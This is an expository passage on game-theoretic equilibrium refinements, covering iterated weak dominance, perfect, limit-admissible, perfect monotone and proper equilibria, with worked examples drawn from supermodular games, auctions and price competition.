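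Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean use conditions weaker than supermodularity. Each player's actions must form a complete lattice, and payoffs must be quasi-supermodular in the player's own action and satisfy single crossing. A player's payoff may jump up, but not down, at the limit of a sequence of the player's own actions. With finitely many types, we can apply their theorem to a Bayesian game by treating each type as a player. Increasing differences is then a safer assumption than single crossing, which can fail when payoffs are averaged over the opponents' types.

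A slightly stronger condition, *strict single crossing*, requires that if a higher action is at least as good as a lower one against some profile of the others' actions, it is strictly better against any higher profile. Under this condition, Kultti and Salonen (1998) show in *Iterated dominance in quasisupermodular games with strict single crossing property* that deleting all weakly dominated actions in the first round, and only strictly dominated ones in later rounds, leads to the least and greatest undominated equilibria. The three-action game meets this condition, and the first round leaves only action 2.

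### Deleting weakly dominated actions again and again

Weak dominance can be applied in more than one round, because removing some actions may make others weakly dominated among those that remain. In the following game, player 1 chooses 0 or 1 and player 2 chooses 0, 1 or 2. Each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 plays 0 | Player 2 plays 1 | Player 2 plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays 0 | 0, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |
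| Player 1 plays 1 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game has strategic complements. Its least equilibrium is (0, 1) and its greatest is (1, 2). Both are admissible, because player 1's action 0 is the better choice if player 2 plays 0. But player 2's action 0 is strictly dominated, and after we delete it, action 1 weakly dominates action 0 for player 1. If we also delete player 1's action 0, player 2 strictly prefers action 2, so only the greatest equilibrium remains. Kultti and Salonen's procedure keeps both equilibria.

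Sobel shows that repeated weak dominance preserves much of the structure that Milgrom and Roberts found for strict dominance. In a finite game, his procedure also leaves a lowest and a highest strategy for each player, and these form equilibria. To find the lower bound in each round, he takes the *largest* best response to the lowest remaining profile, where Milgrom and Roberts take the smallest. Ties at the bottom justify the change, since the larger of two tied actions does at least as well against everything higher. (If smaller actions pay the same as this one against everything that remains, he takes the smallest of them.)

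Sobel's result also covers some games that lack single crossing. His condition, *interval dominance*, applies to a pair of actions only when the higher one is at least as good as every action between them.

Sobel's main application is to communication. In a cheap-talk game, a sender who knows the state of the world sends a costless message to a receiver, who then acts. There is always a "babbling" equilibrium in which the receiver ignores the messages, and deleting strictly dominated strategies does not remove it. Sobel restricts attention to strategies in which higher types send weakly higher messages and the receiver answers higher messages with weakly higher actions. These games do not satisfy even interval dominance, but they satisfy a weaker condition that is enough for his method. Repeatedly deleting weakly dominated strategies then eliminates babbling whenever an informative equilibrium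 exists.

The order of deletion can matter, however. In Wolitzky's game, player 1's row U strictly dominates both M and D. Player 2 prefers L against M, prefers R against D, and is indifferent against U. If we delete only M first, R weakly dominates L, and we end at (U, R). If we delete only D first, L weakly dominates R, and we end at (U, L). Sobel's procedure removes M and D together and keeps both equilibria.

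Leslie Marx and Jeroen Swinkels found a condition in 1997 that rules out such conflicts. It requires that whenever a player is indifferent between two strategies, given what the others do, everyone else is indifferent too. Any two complete sequences of deletions then give essentially the same result. Wolitzky's game violates the condition because when player 1 plays U, player 2 is indifferent between L and R, but player 1 gets 3 from L and 2 from R.

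Sobel's bounds are less reliable with infinitely many actions. In one of his examples, player 1 chooses x₁ between 0 and 1 and gets x₁(x₂ − 1). The highest remaining choice of players 2 and 3 falls from 2 to about 1.41, then to about 1.19, and so on towards 1. As long as it is above 1, choosing 1 is best for player 1 against some remaining choices of player 2. In the limit, x₂ can't exceed 1, so 0 weakly dominates 1, but the upper bound still has player 1 choosing 1.

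Real players may not avoid weakly dominated actions. Two players of the three-action game who have only seen each other play 1 have no evidence that 2 is better, since both actions give the same payoff against 1. Sobel cites evolutionary models, by John Gale, Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson and by Antonio Cabrales and Giovanni Ponti, in which play converges to outcomes that use weakly dominated strategies. He thinks that whether players will be cautious enough to avoid them depends on the setting.

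### When the only equilibrium is weakly dominated

With infinitely many actions, admissibility can discard every equilibrium. Two firms with no costs each set a price between 0 and 1. A single customer, willing to pay up to 1, buys from the cheaper firm, or picks one at random if the prices are equal. If both prices are positive, at least one firm would gain by undercutting. If only one is positive, the firm charging 0 would gain by charging a little more. The only equilibrium is for both to charge 0. But a price of 0 never earns anything, while a price of 0.5 never loses money and earns 0.5 if the rival charges more. (A constant cost per unit changes nothing except that both firms then charge that cost.)

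This game cannot be supermodular, although Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean describe it that way. If it were, Kultti and Salonen's theorem would guarantee an undominated equilibrium, and the game has none. A firm that raises its price from 0.4 to 0.6 gains nothing if its rival charges 0.2, loses 0.4 if its rival charges 0.5, and gains 0.2 if its rival charges 0.8. The gain falls as the rival's price rises from 0.2 to 0.5, so increasing differences and single crossing both fail. The firm's profit also jumps down as its price rises to meet its rival's.

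They infer from their existence theorem that the zero-price equilibrium is perfect. The theorem does not apply, but the conclusion is correct, as we can check directly. In an infinite game, their definition requires trembles to reach every *open set* of actions with positive probability, and an equilibrium is perfect if it is a limit of equilibria of games with vanishing trembles. Let each firm tremble with probability δ to a price drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. In one equilibrium of this game, each firm randomises its intended price, which exceeds p with probability

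(δ/(1 − δ)) · (1/(4p) − 1 + p)

for p between about δ/4 and 0.5. Every price in this range earns δ/4 on average, and no other price earns more. If δ is 0.01, a firm intends to charge more than 0.05 only about 4% of the time. As δ shrinks, the intended prices converge to 0.

So a perfect equilibrium can use weakly dominated actions when there are infinitely many actions. The problem disappears if firms must price in whole cents. Both firms charging one cent is then a strict equilibrium, because each expects half a cent and would get nothing at any other price. Both charging zero is still an equilibrium, but admissibility rules it out. As the smallest unit of money shrinks, the equilibrium in which both firms charge that unit approaches the one in which both charge zero.

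### Limit admissibility

This suggests a weaker test, which Leo Simon and Maxwell Stinchcombe introduced in 1995. In Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean's version, an equilibrium is *limit admissible* if players give zero probability to the interior of the set of weakly dominated actions. A weakly dominated action is in the interior if all actions close enough to it are weakly dominated too. A price of 0 passes because every slightly higher price is undominated. In a finite game, no other action is arbitrarily close, so every weakly dominated action is in the interior and limit admissibility is the same as admissibility.

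Two of Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean's examples show how much of this problem remains in supermodular games. In the first, payoffs are continuous and player 2 is indifferent between all actions. Player 1 has an action a that always gives a payoff of −1, and an action b that gives the same payoff except against one action of player 2, where it gives −0.5, so b weakly dominates a. But player 1 also has an infinite sequence of actions that approach a. The trembles can be chosen so that later and later actions in the sequence give a higher expected payoff than b and all the earlier ones. Player 1's best responses therefore converge to a, even though b does better than a against every completely mixed strategy.

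An equilibrium in which player 1 plays action *a* is therefore perfect, because only the limit of the best responses matters. The equilibrium is still limit admissible. Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean note that every perfect equilibrium is limit admissible when payoffs are continuous.

In the second example, payoffs are discontinuous and a perfect equilibrium fails even limit admissibility. Both players choose a number between 0 and 1. Player 2 gets 1 for choosing exactly 1 and 0 otherwise. Player 1 gets −1 if player 2 chooses exactly 0 and player 1's number is below 0.5, and otherwise gets player 2's number. Every number below 0.5 is weakly dominated for player 1. But if player 2's trembles are spread continuously, player 2 trembles to exactly 0 with probability zero. Player 1 is then indifferent between all numbers, so an equilibrium in which player 1 chooses 0 and player 2 chooses 1 is perfect.

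Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean show in Theorem 3 that a supermodular game has a pure equilibrium that is both perfect and limit admissible if the game satisfies a weak continuity condition called *sequential better-reply security*. Such an equilibrium avoids this problem. The condition concerns any sequence of profiles that converges to a non-equilibrium and whose payoffs also converge. Infinitely often along the sequence, some player must be able to deviate and earn more than their limiting payoff by a fixed margin.

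The proof adds small trembles to the game, which remains supermodular. Kultti and Salonen's theorem then gives an undominated pure equilibrium for each size of tremble. Any action that is weakly dominated in the original game is also weakly dominated in the game with trembles, so these equilibria avoid all such actions. As the trembles vanish, some of these equilibria converge to a perfect equilibrium. Its actions are limits of undominated actions, so they cannot lie in the interior of the dominated set. In the second example, both players choosing 1 is such an equilibrium.

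Flesch and colleagues change both the trembles and the test. Under their definition of perfection, trembles must eventually give positive probability to every set of actions that some available strategy could reach with positive probability. So if a player can choose exactly 0, the trembles must eventually give 0 positive probability. This removes the bad equilibrium in the second example, since player 1 would strictly prefer a number of at least 0.5. In one of their coordination games, two players choose numbers between 0 and 1, and both get 1 only if both choose exactly 1. Continuous trembles would leave many equilibria with a payoff of 0, but under the new definition only "both choose 1" is perfect.

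They replace limit admissibility with *limit undominatedness*, which requires each player's whole strategy to be a limit of undominated strategies. The coin toss between low and high satisfies limit admissibility because neither action is dominated, but it violates limit undominatedness because the mixture is dominated. They prove that every perfect equilibrium satisfies limit undominatedness if payoffs are continuous and meet some technical conditions. The theorem does not cover the pricing game, because profits jump when one firm undercuts the other.

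Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *All Games Have Equilibria*, keep the stricter standard but allow random choices with *finitely additive* probabilities, for which the probabilities of infinitely many separate events need not add up to the probability that one of them occurs. Every game with bounded payoffs then has an equilibrium that is a limit of equilibria of finite versions of the game, and each of those equilibria survives repeated deletion of weakly dominated strategies. The limit puts no probability on the strategies that repeated weak dominance removes. In the pricing game, a firm's price can then be below any given positive number with probability one and exactly 0 with probability zero.

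## When an equilibrium can be both perfect and monotone in type

In the first-price auction described earlier, bidder 1 always bids 5 and bidder 2 always bids 6. This equilibrium is monotone in type because neither bid depends on the bidder's value, so a higher value never leads to a lower bid. But a bid of 5 is weakly dominated for bidder 1, so the equilibrium is not perfect. To combine both properties, He and colleagues look for what they call *perfect monotone equilibria*. Monotone equilibria are easy to interpret, since bidders with higher values bid more and firms with higher costs charge more. Perfection ensures that this pattern does not depend on players being certain that nobody will make a mistake.

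The same auction also has a perfect monotone equilibrium. Bidder 2, whose value is between 7 and 8, always bids 3. Bidder 1, whose value v is between 0 and 5, bids 0 if v is below 1.5, bids 1 if v is between 1.5 and 3, and bids 3 if v is higher. Only the types above 3 ever win on purpose, by tying with bidder 2. The lower types expect to lose, so mistakes determine what they should bid. Suppose bidder 2 accidentally bids 0, 1 or 2, each with the same small probability q. Since ties go to each bidder half the time, bidder 1 expects

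- 0.5qv from bidding 0,
- 1.5q(v − 1) from bidding 1, and
- 2.5q(v − 2) from bidding 2.

The first is the largest when v is below 1.5, and the second is the largest when v is between 1.5 and 3.5. Types below 3 would lose money by winning at 3 or more, so the plan is optimal for them. Types above 3 earn (v − 3)/2 from a tie, which is more than the v − 4 they would earn by bidding 4, except when v is exactly 5 and the two are equal. Bidder 2 wins 80% of the time with a bid of 3. Any other bid would earn less, except that a bid of 4 earns the same when bidder 2's value is exactly 8.

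### Monotone equilibria without strategic complements

In games with strategic complements, iterated best responses lead to monotone equilibria under Van Zandt and Vives's conditions. Many auctions need a different method because bids are not always strategic complements. In a first-price auction, for example, a bidder may bid more when a rival bids slightly higher, but bid less and accept winning less often when the rival bids much higher.

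Athey (2001), in *Single Crossing Properties and the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria*, assumes only that a player's best response is monotone whenever the opponents' strategies are monotone. This holds if the player's interim payoff satisfies single crossing in own action and type. Under this assumption, a game with finitely many actions has a monotone equilibrium if no single type has positive probability. Athey extends the result to a continuum of actions by taking limits of equilibria of games with finitely many actions. The extension includes first-price auctions, where payoffs are discontinuous.

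Matching pennies shows why a continuum of types helps. Without types, the game has no pure equilibrium. But suppose each player has a private type, uniform on [0, 1], that does not affect payoffs. If both play heads when their type is below 0.5 and tails when it is above, each faces an opponent who plays heads half the time, so neither can gain by deviating. The types replace a coin toss, and the strategies are monotone if we rank tails above heads.

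With finitely many actions on a single scale, a monotone strategy can be described by a list of cutoff types. Athey could therefore apply Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which requires the set of best responses to be convex. In 2003, David McAdams extended the result to types and actions with several dimensions, again by proving convexity.

*On the Existence of Monotone Pure-Strategy Equilibria in Bayesian Games* (Reny, 2011) showed that the set of monotone best responses only needs to be *contractible*, rather than convex. A set is contractible if we can shrink it continuously to a single point without leaving the set. Let s be any monotone best response and S the largest one. Suppose types above some threshold follow S and types below it follow s. Every type still plays a best response, and the combined strategy is monotone because S is never lower than s. Lowering the threshold from the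 top of the type range to the bottom turns s into S, and the strategy changes continuously because no single type has positive probability.

The argument makes no use of single crossing. As Reny points out, single crossing helps only to guarantee that a monotone best response exists in the first place. Reny's theorem also requires that if two monotone best responses exist, the strategy that takes the higher action at each type is a best response too. (When two actions are not comparable, their join takes the place of the higher one.)

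None of these theorems excludes weakly dominated actions. In some auctions, Reny could exclude them by considering only strategies in which bidders never bid above their value. He and colleagues give two examples showing that this kind of restriction does not always work.

### When the undominated actions cannot be ranked

In the first example, two players each choose an action with two parts, each of which is 0 or 1. Types are independent and uniform on [0, 1], and they do not affect payoffs. The table shows how much more player 1 gets from each action than from (0, 0).

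| Player 1's action | Player 2 plays (0, 0) | Player 2 plays (0, 1) | Player 2 plays (1, 0) | Player 2 plays (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −7 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | −1 | 7 | −0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For player 2, (1, 0) and (1, 1) are strictly dominated. Player 2 prefers (0, 1) if player 1 always plays (0, 1), and (0, 0) if player 1 always plays (1, 0).

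The game has a monotone equilibrium in which player 1 plays (0, 0) below type 4/5 and (1, 1) above it, and player 2 plays (0, 0) below type 7/8 and (0, 1) above it. Player 1 is indifferent between all four actions because 7/8 × 1 = 1/8 × 7, and player 2 is indifferent between the two undominated actions.

But player 1 could toss a coin between (0, 1) and (1, 0) instead. The coin toss does exactly as well as (0, 0) and (1, 1) against three of player 2's actions and better by 0.25 against (1, 0), so it weakly dominates both of player 1's equilibrium actions. Player 2 never plays (1, 0) on purpose, but might do so by mistake.

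That leaves player 1 with (0, 1) and (1, 0), and neither is higher than the other. A monotone strategy cannot switch between them as the type rises, so player 1 must play the same action at every type. If that action is (0, 1), player 2 always plays (0, 1), and player 1 then prefers (1, 0). If it is (1, 0), player 2 always plays (0, 0), and player 1 then prefers (0, 1). The best responses cycle as in matching pennies, but monotonicity prevents player 1 from using the type to randomize between the two actions. No monotone equilibrium is admissible, so none is perfect.

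If we drop monotonicity, a perfect equilibrium exists. Player 1 plays (0, 1) when its type is below 4/5 and (1, 0) when its type is above 4/5, and player 2 plays as before. With suitably balanced trembles, each of these two actions yields player 1 0.25 times the probability that player 2 plays (1, 0), while player 1's other two actions yield zero.

The game satisfies quasi-supermodularity when opponents play monotone strategies, but not supermodularity. Against (1, 0), player 1's payoffs from (0, 1) and (1, 0) add up to 0.5, while those from their join and meet add up to 0. Supermodularity would rule this problem out because it requires the payoffs from the join and meet to add up to at least as much as those from (0, 1) and (1, 0). A coin toss between (0, 1) and (1, 0) then could not weakly dominate both the join and the meet.

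### When trembles reverse the order of types

In the second example, each player has only two actions, 1 and 2, so the actions can always be ranked. Types are again independent and uniform on [0, 1], but they now affect player 1's payoff. Player 1's gain from playing 2 instead of 1 is

- (t₁ − t₂)/6 − 5/24 if player 2 plays 1, and
- 3/2 + t₂/2 − 7t₁/6 if player 2 plays 2.

Player 1's gain from playing action 2 instead of action 1 is always negative if player 2 plays action 1 and always positive if player 2 plays action 2, so player 1 wants to match player 2. Player 2 wants to mismatch, since switching from action 1 to action 2 raises player 2's payoff by 2 if player 1 plays action 1 and lowers it by 8 if player 1 plays action 2.

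Suppose player 2 plays 1 below a cutoff x₂ and 2 above it. Averaging over player 2's types, player 1's interim gain from playing 2 is

(7/4 − 2x₂)(1 + x₂/6 − 2t₁/3).

The second factor is positive for every type, so the sign of the gain depends only on x₂. All of player 1's types prefer 2 if x₂ is below 7/8 and 1 if it is above, so single crossing holds. But when x₂ is below 7/8, the gain shrinks as t₁ rises, so increasing differences fail.

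Player 2 prefers action 2 if player 1's cutoff is above 4/5 and action 1 if it is below. The only monotone equilibrium has cutoffs of 4/5 for player 1 and 7/8 for player 2, and in it every type of both players is indifferent.

Trembles can break this indifference in a way that works against monotonicity. When player 2 plays 2 with probability 1/8, player 1's gain from choosing 2 does not depend on t₁, because 7/8 × 1/6 = 1/8 × 7/6. If trembles make player 2 play 2 more often than that, the gain falls as t₁ rises, so if only some types choose 2, they are the lowest ones. For example, if every type of player 2 trembles with the same probability ε, the gain is ε(35/24 − t₁), which is positive for every type but largest for the lowest.

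If trembles reduce the frequency with which player 2 plays action 2, or leave it at 1/8, every type of player 1 strictly prefers action 1. This is because trembles shift some of player 2's use of action 2 from high types to low types, and playing action 2 is worth less to player 1 against low types.

In the game's only monotone equilibrium, player 1's low types choose 1 and high types choose 2. No trembles produce that pattern, so the game has no perfect monotone equilibrium.

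The game does have a perfect equilibrium in which both players' actions fall as their types rise. Player 1 plays 2 when her type is below 1/5, and player 2 plays 2 when his type is below about 0.172. This equilibrium would count as monotone if we reversed the order of both players' types.

Neither example has strategic complements. In the first, player 1's gain from moving from (0, 0) to (0, 1) falls from 1 to −7 when player 2 makes the same move. In the second, player 2 wants to mismatch. The examples therefore show what can go wrong in the wider class of games studied by Athey, McAdams and Reny, but not in games with strategic complements, the main subject here.

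### Two conditions that are enough

He and colleagues prove that a game with finitely many actions has a perfect monotone equilibrium if the following holds whenever a player's opponents use monotone strategies:

- The player's interim payoff has increasing differences in the player's own action and type.
- The interim payoff is supermodular in the player's own action.

The second condition holds automatically when actions are single numbers. As in Athey's theorem, each individual type must have probability zero. The theorem does not require strategic complements, so it also covers matching pennies with irrelevant types.

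The proof builds trembles into the game, as Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean do. Each player trembles with probability 1/m, in the same way at every type.

Suppose the opponents intend to follow monotone strategies but may tremble. If the probability of trembling to an action is the same for every type, a tremble to that action is equivalent to following the constant strategy "always play this action", which is also monotone. The perturbed interim payoff is therefore an average of interim payoffs against monotone strategies, plus a term that the player's intended action does not affect. Averaging preserves increasing differences and supermodularity, so the perturbed game meets both conditions and, by Reny's theorem, has a monotone equilibrium.

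As m grows, the monotone strategies form a sequence. Some subsequence converges at almost every type, by Helly's selection theorem, which Reny generalised. With finitely many actions, the action at each such type eventually stops changing along this subsequence. From then on, that action is a best response to the trembling opponents, so the limit is perfect. The limit is monotone because every strategy in the sequence is.

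The averaging step is where single crossing is too weak. In the second example, consider two constant strategies for player 2:

| | Gain from playing 2 at t₁ = 0 | Gain from playing 2 at t₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 2 always plays 2 | 1.75 | 0.583 |
| Player 2 always plays 1 | −0.292 | −0.125 |
| 15% the first, 85% the second | 0.015 | −0.019 |

Both types prefer the same action against each constant strategy, but against the mixture the low type prefers the high action and the high type prefers the low one. Quah and Strulovici's warning about averaging therefore applies to trembles as well as to uncertainty about opponents' types.

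He et al. call their two conditions tight. Their examples show that the theorem fails if single crossing replaces increasing differences, or if quasi-supermodularity replaces supermodularity. A game that violates the conditions may still have a perfect monotone equilibrium.

### Supermodular games with affiliated types

For supermodular games, we can check the conditions from payoffs and the distribution of types, without working out interim payoffs. Types with joint density f are *affiliated* if, for any two type profiles t and t′,

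f(t ∨ t′) · f(t ∧ t′) ≥ f(t) · f(t′).

With two players, types are affiliated if the density when both types are high times the density when both are low is at least the product of the densities when one is high and the other low. Suppose two types lie between 0 and 1, with a density of 1.6 if they are in the same half of the interval and 0.4 otherwise. They are affiliated, since 1.6 × 1.6 exceeds 0.4 × 0.4. A player whose type is in the top half believes with probability 0.8 that the other's type is too, while a player whose type is in the bottom half believes with probability 0.2 that the other's is in the top half. Independent types are also affiliated, because the two products are then equal.

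He and colleagues show that a perfect monotone equilibrium exists if types are affiliated and each player's payoff is supermodular in the action profile and has increasing differences in the player's own action and every player's type. These assumptions imply Van Zandt and Vives's conditions, so higher types choose higher actions for the same reasons as before.

The result establishes that a perfect monotone equilibrium exists but does not determine whether it is the least equilibrium, the greatest or one in between. It is the least in the game where both players get 1 only if both choose 0, and the greatest when the action labels are swapped. It is the middle one in the three-action game where only "both play 2" is admissible, which the theorem covers once irrelevant types are added. A game can also have several perfect monotone equilibria. In the uniform investment game with b = 2 and c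 = 1.5, "everyone invests", "nobody invests" and the cutoff at 0.5 all qualify, because almost every type strictly prefers its action in each.

If we take the least equilibrium of each perturbed game and let the trembles vanish, the limit is perfect and monotone, since the perturbed games meet Van Zandt and Vives's conditions. But the limit can depend on the trembles, so it may not be the lowest perfect monotone equilibrium. In Wolitzky's game, if player 1 trembles to D more often than to M, the least equilibrium of each perturbed game is (U, R). The limit is therefore also (U, R), although (U, L) is lower and also perfect.

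### Auctions and price competition

In auctions for a single object, payoffs jump when one bid overtakes another, so the theorem does not apply directly when bids can be any amount. He and colleagues prove separately that perfect monotone equilibria exist in first-price auctions with affiliated values and, under further conditions on payoffs, in all-pay auctions. They also prove existence for price competition between firms with affiliated private costs, assuming that total demand is inelastic enough for price times quantity to rise with price.

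Their proof approximates the game with versions that have trembles and finitely many bids, where each bidder's possible bids are chosen so that two bidders can tie only by staying out. The main difficulty is showing that ties for the highest bid also have probability zero in the limit. Because the original game has infinitely many actions, the proof guarantees only that the resulting equilibria are limit admissible.

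The original theorem applies to uniform-price auctions of several identical units if bids come from a finite grid, bidders are risk-neutral and their types are independent. Increasing differences hold because a higher bid never wins fewer units and an extra unit is worth more to a higher type.

This result can fail when bidders are risk-averse. In an example that He and colleagues adapt from McAdams, two units are for sale. Bidder 1 wants both and values each at t₁, drawn uniformly between 3 and 5. Bidder 2 wants one and values it at t₂, drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. Bids are whole numbers from 0 to 5, bidder 1 bids separately for each unit, and winners pay the third-highest bid. Bidder 1's utility equals the surplus up to 4.5 and stays at 4.5 for any larger surplus.

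We can check directly that no perfect equilibrium is monotone:

- If bidder 1 bids 0 for the second unit, the price is 0 and bidder 1 gets at least one unit for free. Types above 4.5 then have the highest utility they can get. A positive second bid might raise the price, so it is weakly dominated for them, and in a perfect equilibrium they bid 0 for the second unit.
- In a monotone equilibrium, all lower types must then bid 0 for the second unit too.
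- But a type of 3.75 does better by bidding 3 for both units. In a perfect equilibrium, bidder 2 never bids more than 2, and bids at most 1 when t₂ is below 1. Bidder 1 therefore wins both units, for a utility of 4.5 at least half the time and never less than 3.5. The average is at least 4, compared with 3.75 from one free unit. (If bidder 2 also bids 0, a second bid of 0 might win, but bidding 3 for both is still better on average.)

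The auction has a monotone equilibrium that is not perfect. Bidder 1 bids 1 for one unit and 0 for the other when its type is below 3.5, and bids 3 for both units when its type is above 3.5. Bidder 2 bids 1 when its type is below 2/3 and 2 when its type is above 2/3. The equilibrium is imperfect because a bid of 2 is weakly dominated for bidder 2's types between 2/3 and 1.

Sometimes a different order on types solves the problem. Reny considers risk-averse bidders with a separate value for each unit. A bidder who values the first unit more may be less eager for the second, because winning the first leaves the bidder better off and makes further surplus less valuable. Reny therefore ranks one type above another only if its value for the second unit is higher by enough to offset this effect, and likewise for later units.

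In one case, a higher type's second value must exceed the lower type's by at least half the difference between their first values. A type with values of 0.6 and 0.4 is then not higher than one with values of 0.4 and 0.35, because its second value is only 0.05 higher, not the required 0.1. He and colleagues show that a perfect monotone equilibrium exists under this order if types are independent. This notion of monotonicity is weaker because fewer pairs of types are comparable. The order also requires that utility always rise with surplus, so the result does not apply to a bidder whose utility stops rising at 4.5.

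Correlated types can cause the same failure even when everyone is risk-neutral. In another version of the two-unit auction, there is a probability of 1/2 that t₁ is between 2 and 3 and t₂ is between 0 and 1. Otherwise, t₁ is between 3 and 4 and t₂ is between 4 and 5. These types are affiliated, but He and colleagues show that no perfect monotone equilibrium exists. When t₁ is high, bidder 1 knows that the rival is strong and prefers winning one unit at a low price to competing for two at high prices. When t₁ is low, the rival is weak and both units are worth pursuing. Expecting a stronger opponent therefore discourages the high type from bidding for both units, whereas in a supermodular game it would encourage a higher action.

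## Proper equilibrium: when costly mistakes are rarer

An equilibrium is perfect if its actions stay optimal under at least one pattern of vanishing mistakes, even an odd one. The pattern may, for example, require players to choose a disastrous action by mistake more often than a harmless one. Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, allowed only patterns in which mistakes that reduce a player's payoff more are much rarer.

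For ε between 0 and 1, a completely mixed profile is *ε-proper* if every player uses each action at most ε times as often as any action that gives them a strictly higher payoff against the others' strategies. A *proper equilibrium* is a limit of ε-proper profiles as ε shrinks to zero.

If ε is 0.01 and a player has three actions with different payoffs, the second-best action can be at most a hundredth as likely as the best, and the worst at most a hundredth as likely as the second-best. These limits depend only on the order of the payoffs. A mistake that lowers the payoff by 1,000 must be at most a hundredth as likely as one that lowers it by 1, and the same limit applies to a mistake that lowers it by 2. If two actions give the same payoff, the definition does not restrict their relative probability.

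Every proper equilibrium is perfect. In an ε-proper profile, any action that is not a best response has probability at most ε. An action that has positive probability in the limit as ε goes to zero must therefore be a best response once ε is small enough. Myerson gave a game with a perfect equilibrium that is not proper.

### Myerson's game

Two players each choose 1, 2 or 3, and both always receive the same payoff.

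| Own action | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 | Other plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −9 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −7 |
| 3 | −9 | −7 | −7 |
| Gain from moving from 1 to 2 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Gain from moving from 2 to 3 | −9 | −7 | 0 |

Both gains rise from left to right, so the game has strategic complements. The only equilibria are "both play 1", "both play 2" and "both play 3". A player is willing to play 3 only if the other is certain to play 3. If neither ever plays 3, any chance that the other plays 1 makes 1 the only best response.

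Action 2 weakly dominates action 3, so the greatest equilibrium is not perfect. The least equilibrium is strict and therefore perfect. In the remaining equilibrium, both players play 2, and each would get 0 from either 1 or 2 if the other made no mistakes. Suppose the other player slips to 1 with probability x and to 3 with probability y. Playing 2 instead of 1 then raises a player's expected payoff by 2y − x, so 2 remains optimal if slips to 3 are at least half as likely as slips to 1. Dán's (2025) lecture slides, *Computational Game Theory*, give each slip probability ε. Action 1 then gives −8ε, action 2 gives −7ε and action 3 gives −7 − 2ε, so the equilibrium is perfect.

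Equally likely slips are implausible here. If the other player is almost certain to play 2, slipping to 3 lowers a player's payoff by about 7, while slipping to 1 lowers it by almost nothing. In an ε-proper profile, the probability y of slipping to 3 is therefore at most ε times the probability x of slipping to 1, and the gain from playing 2 instead of 1 is at most (2ε − 1)x. If ε is below 0.5, this gain is negative, so a player must use 2 at most ε times as often as 1. No such profile stays close to "both play 2", so only the least equilibrium is proper.

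Reversing the order of the actions would make the proper equilibrium the greatest one. It can also be the greatest under a natural order, as in a game of van Damme's that Hillas (1996), in *On the Relation Between Perfect Equilibria in Extensive Form Games*, discusses. Player 1 chooses between a bad joint project, a safe project of their own and a good joint project. Player 2 chooses low or high effort, which has no effect on the safe project. Each cell lists player 1's payoff first. (The projects are added here for illustration.)

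| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Bad project | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Safe project | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Good project | 1, 0 | 4, 1 |

In the least equilibrium, player 1 chooses the safe project and player 2 plans low effort. This equilibrium is perfect if player 1 mistakenly chooses the bad project at least as often as the good one. But against low effort, player 1 loses 2 by choosing the bad project and only 1 by choosing the good one. In an ε-proper profile, player 2 must therefore consider the good project much more likely than the bad one, and so prefers high effort. The only proper equilibrium is the greatest one, in which player 1 chooses the good project and player 2 plans high effort.

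The same game shows why properness appeals to people who study games with successive moves. Suppose player 1 first decides whether to choose the good project and, if not, then chooses between the other two. Mistakes at different decisions can have any relative likelihood, so the low equilibrium satisfies *quasi-perfection*, a version of perfection in which players allow for others' mistakes but not for their own later ones. If player 1 instead first decides whether to take the safe project, and only then chooses between the good and bad ones, the low equilibrium is not quasi-perfect, because the good project is clearly better at the second decision and the bad one must be the rarer choice. Van Damme proved in 1984 that a proper equilibrium is quasi-perfect however the decisions are arranged. Hillas shows that the converse is false by giving an equilibrium that is quasi-perfect in every arrangement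 but not proper.

### The effect of adding a bad action

Without action 3, both players in Myerson's game get 1 if both play 1, and 0 otherwise. This is the binary game of He and colleagues with different labels, and "both play 1" is its only perfect equilibrium. Adding action 3, which nobody would want to use, makes "both play 2" perfect as well. It seems wrong for a refinement to depend on such an action. "Both play 1" is the only proper equilibrium with or without action 3.

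Repeatedly deleting weakly dominated actions gives the same answer, as Koriyama and Núñez (2013) point out in *Hybrid Procedures*. This deletes action 3 first, after which action 1 weakly dominates action 2.

Properness is still open to the complaint in some games, because adding one strictly dominated action can move the selection from the least equilibrium to the greatest. In Wolitzky's game, player 1 always does best with U, and player 2 prefers L if slips to M are more common than slips to D, and R if they are less common. Consider a version in which player 1's payoff from M is always 2 lower than from U, and the payoff from D is always 1 lower than from U. If D is not available, M is the only possible mistake, so player 2 strictly prefers L and only the least equilibrium, (U, L), is proper. If D is available, slips to D must be much more common than slips to M, so player 2 strictly prefers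 R and only the greatest equilibrium, (U, R), is proper.

Koriyama and Núñez quote Larry Samuelson's remark that deleting a dominated strategy can affect the set of proper equilibria. Samuelson suggested deleting dominated strategies first and then applying properness to the remaining game. But Koriyama and Núñez show that this procedure can select an equilibrium that is not proper in the full game. The game below is their example, minus one action of player 1 that the argument does not need. Each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

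| Player 2's action | Player 1 plays T | Player 1 plays M |
|---|---|---|
| L | 2, 3 | 2, 2 |
| C | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| R | 0, 4 | 1, −1 |

L strictly dominates C for player 2. After C is deleted, M weakly dominates T, and player 2's best response to M is L, so the procedure ends at (M, L). At (M, L) in the full game, player 2 loses 2 by slipping to C and 3 by slipping to R. Slips to C must therefore be far more common than slips to R, which makes T better than M for player 1. In the only proper equilibrium, player 1 plays M 80% of the time, and player 2 loses the same amount by slipping to C as by slipping to R.

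Marx and Swinkels's condition rules out this conflict. It requires that whenever a player can switch actions without changing their own payoff, the switch leaves every other player's payoff unchanged too. Koriyama and Núñez prove that if a game satisfies a slightly stronger version of this condition and repeated deletion leaves a single profile, some proper equilibrium has the same outcome as that profile. Myerson's game satisfies the condition because its players have identical payoffs. The result does not extend to games in which several profiles survive. In one such game, which also satisfies the condition, adding two strictly dominated actions makes some proper equilibria improper.

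### Ranking mistakes when players have types

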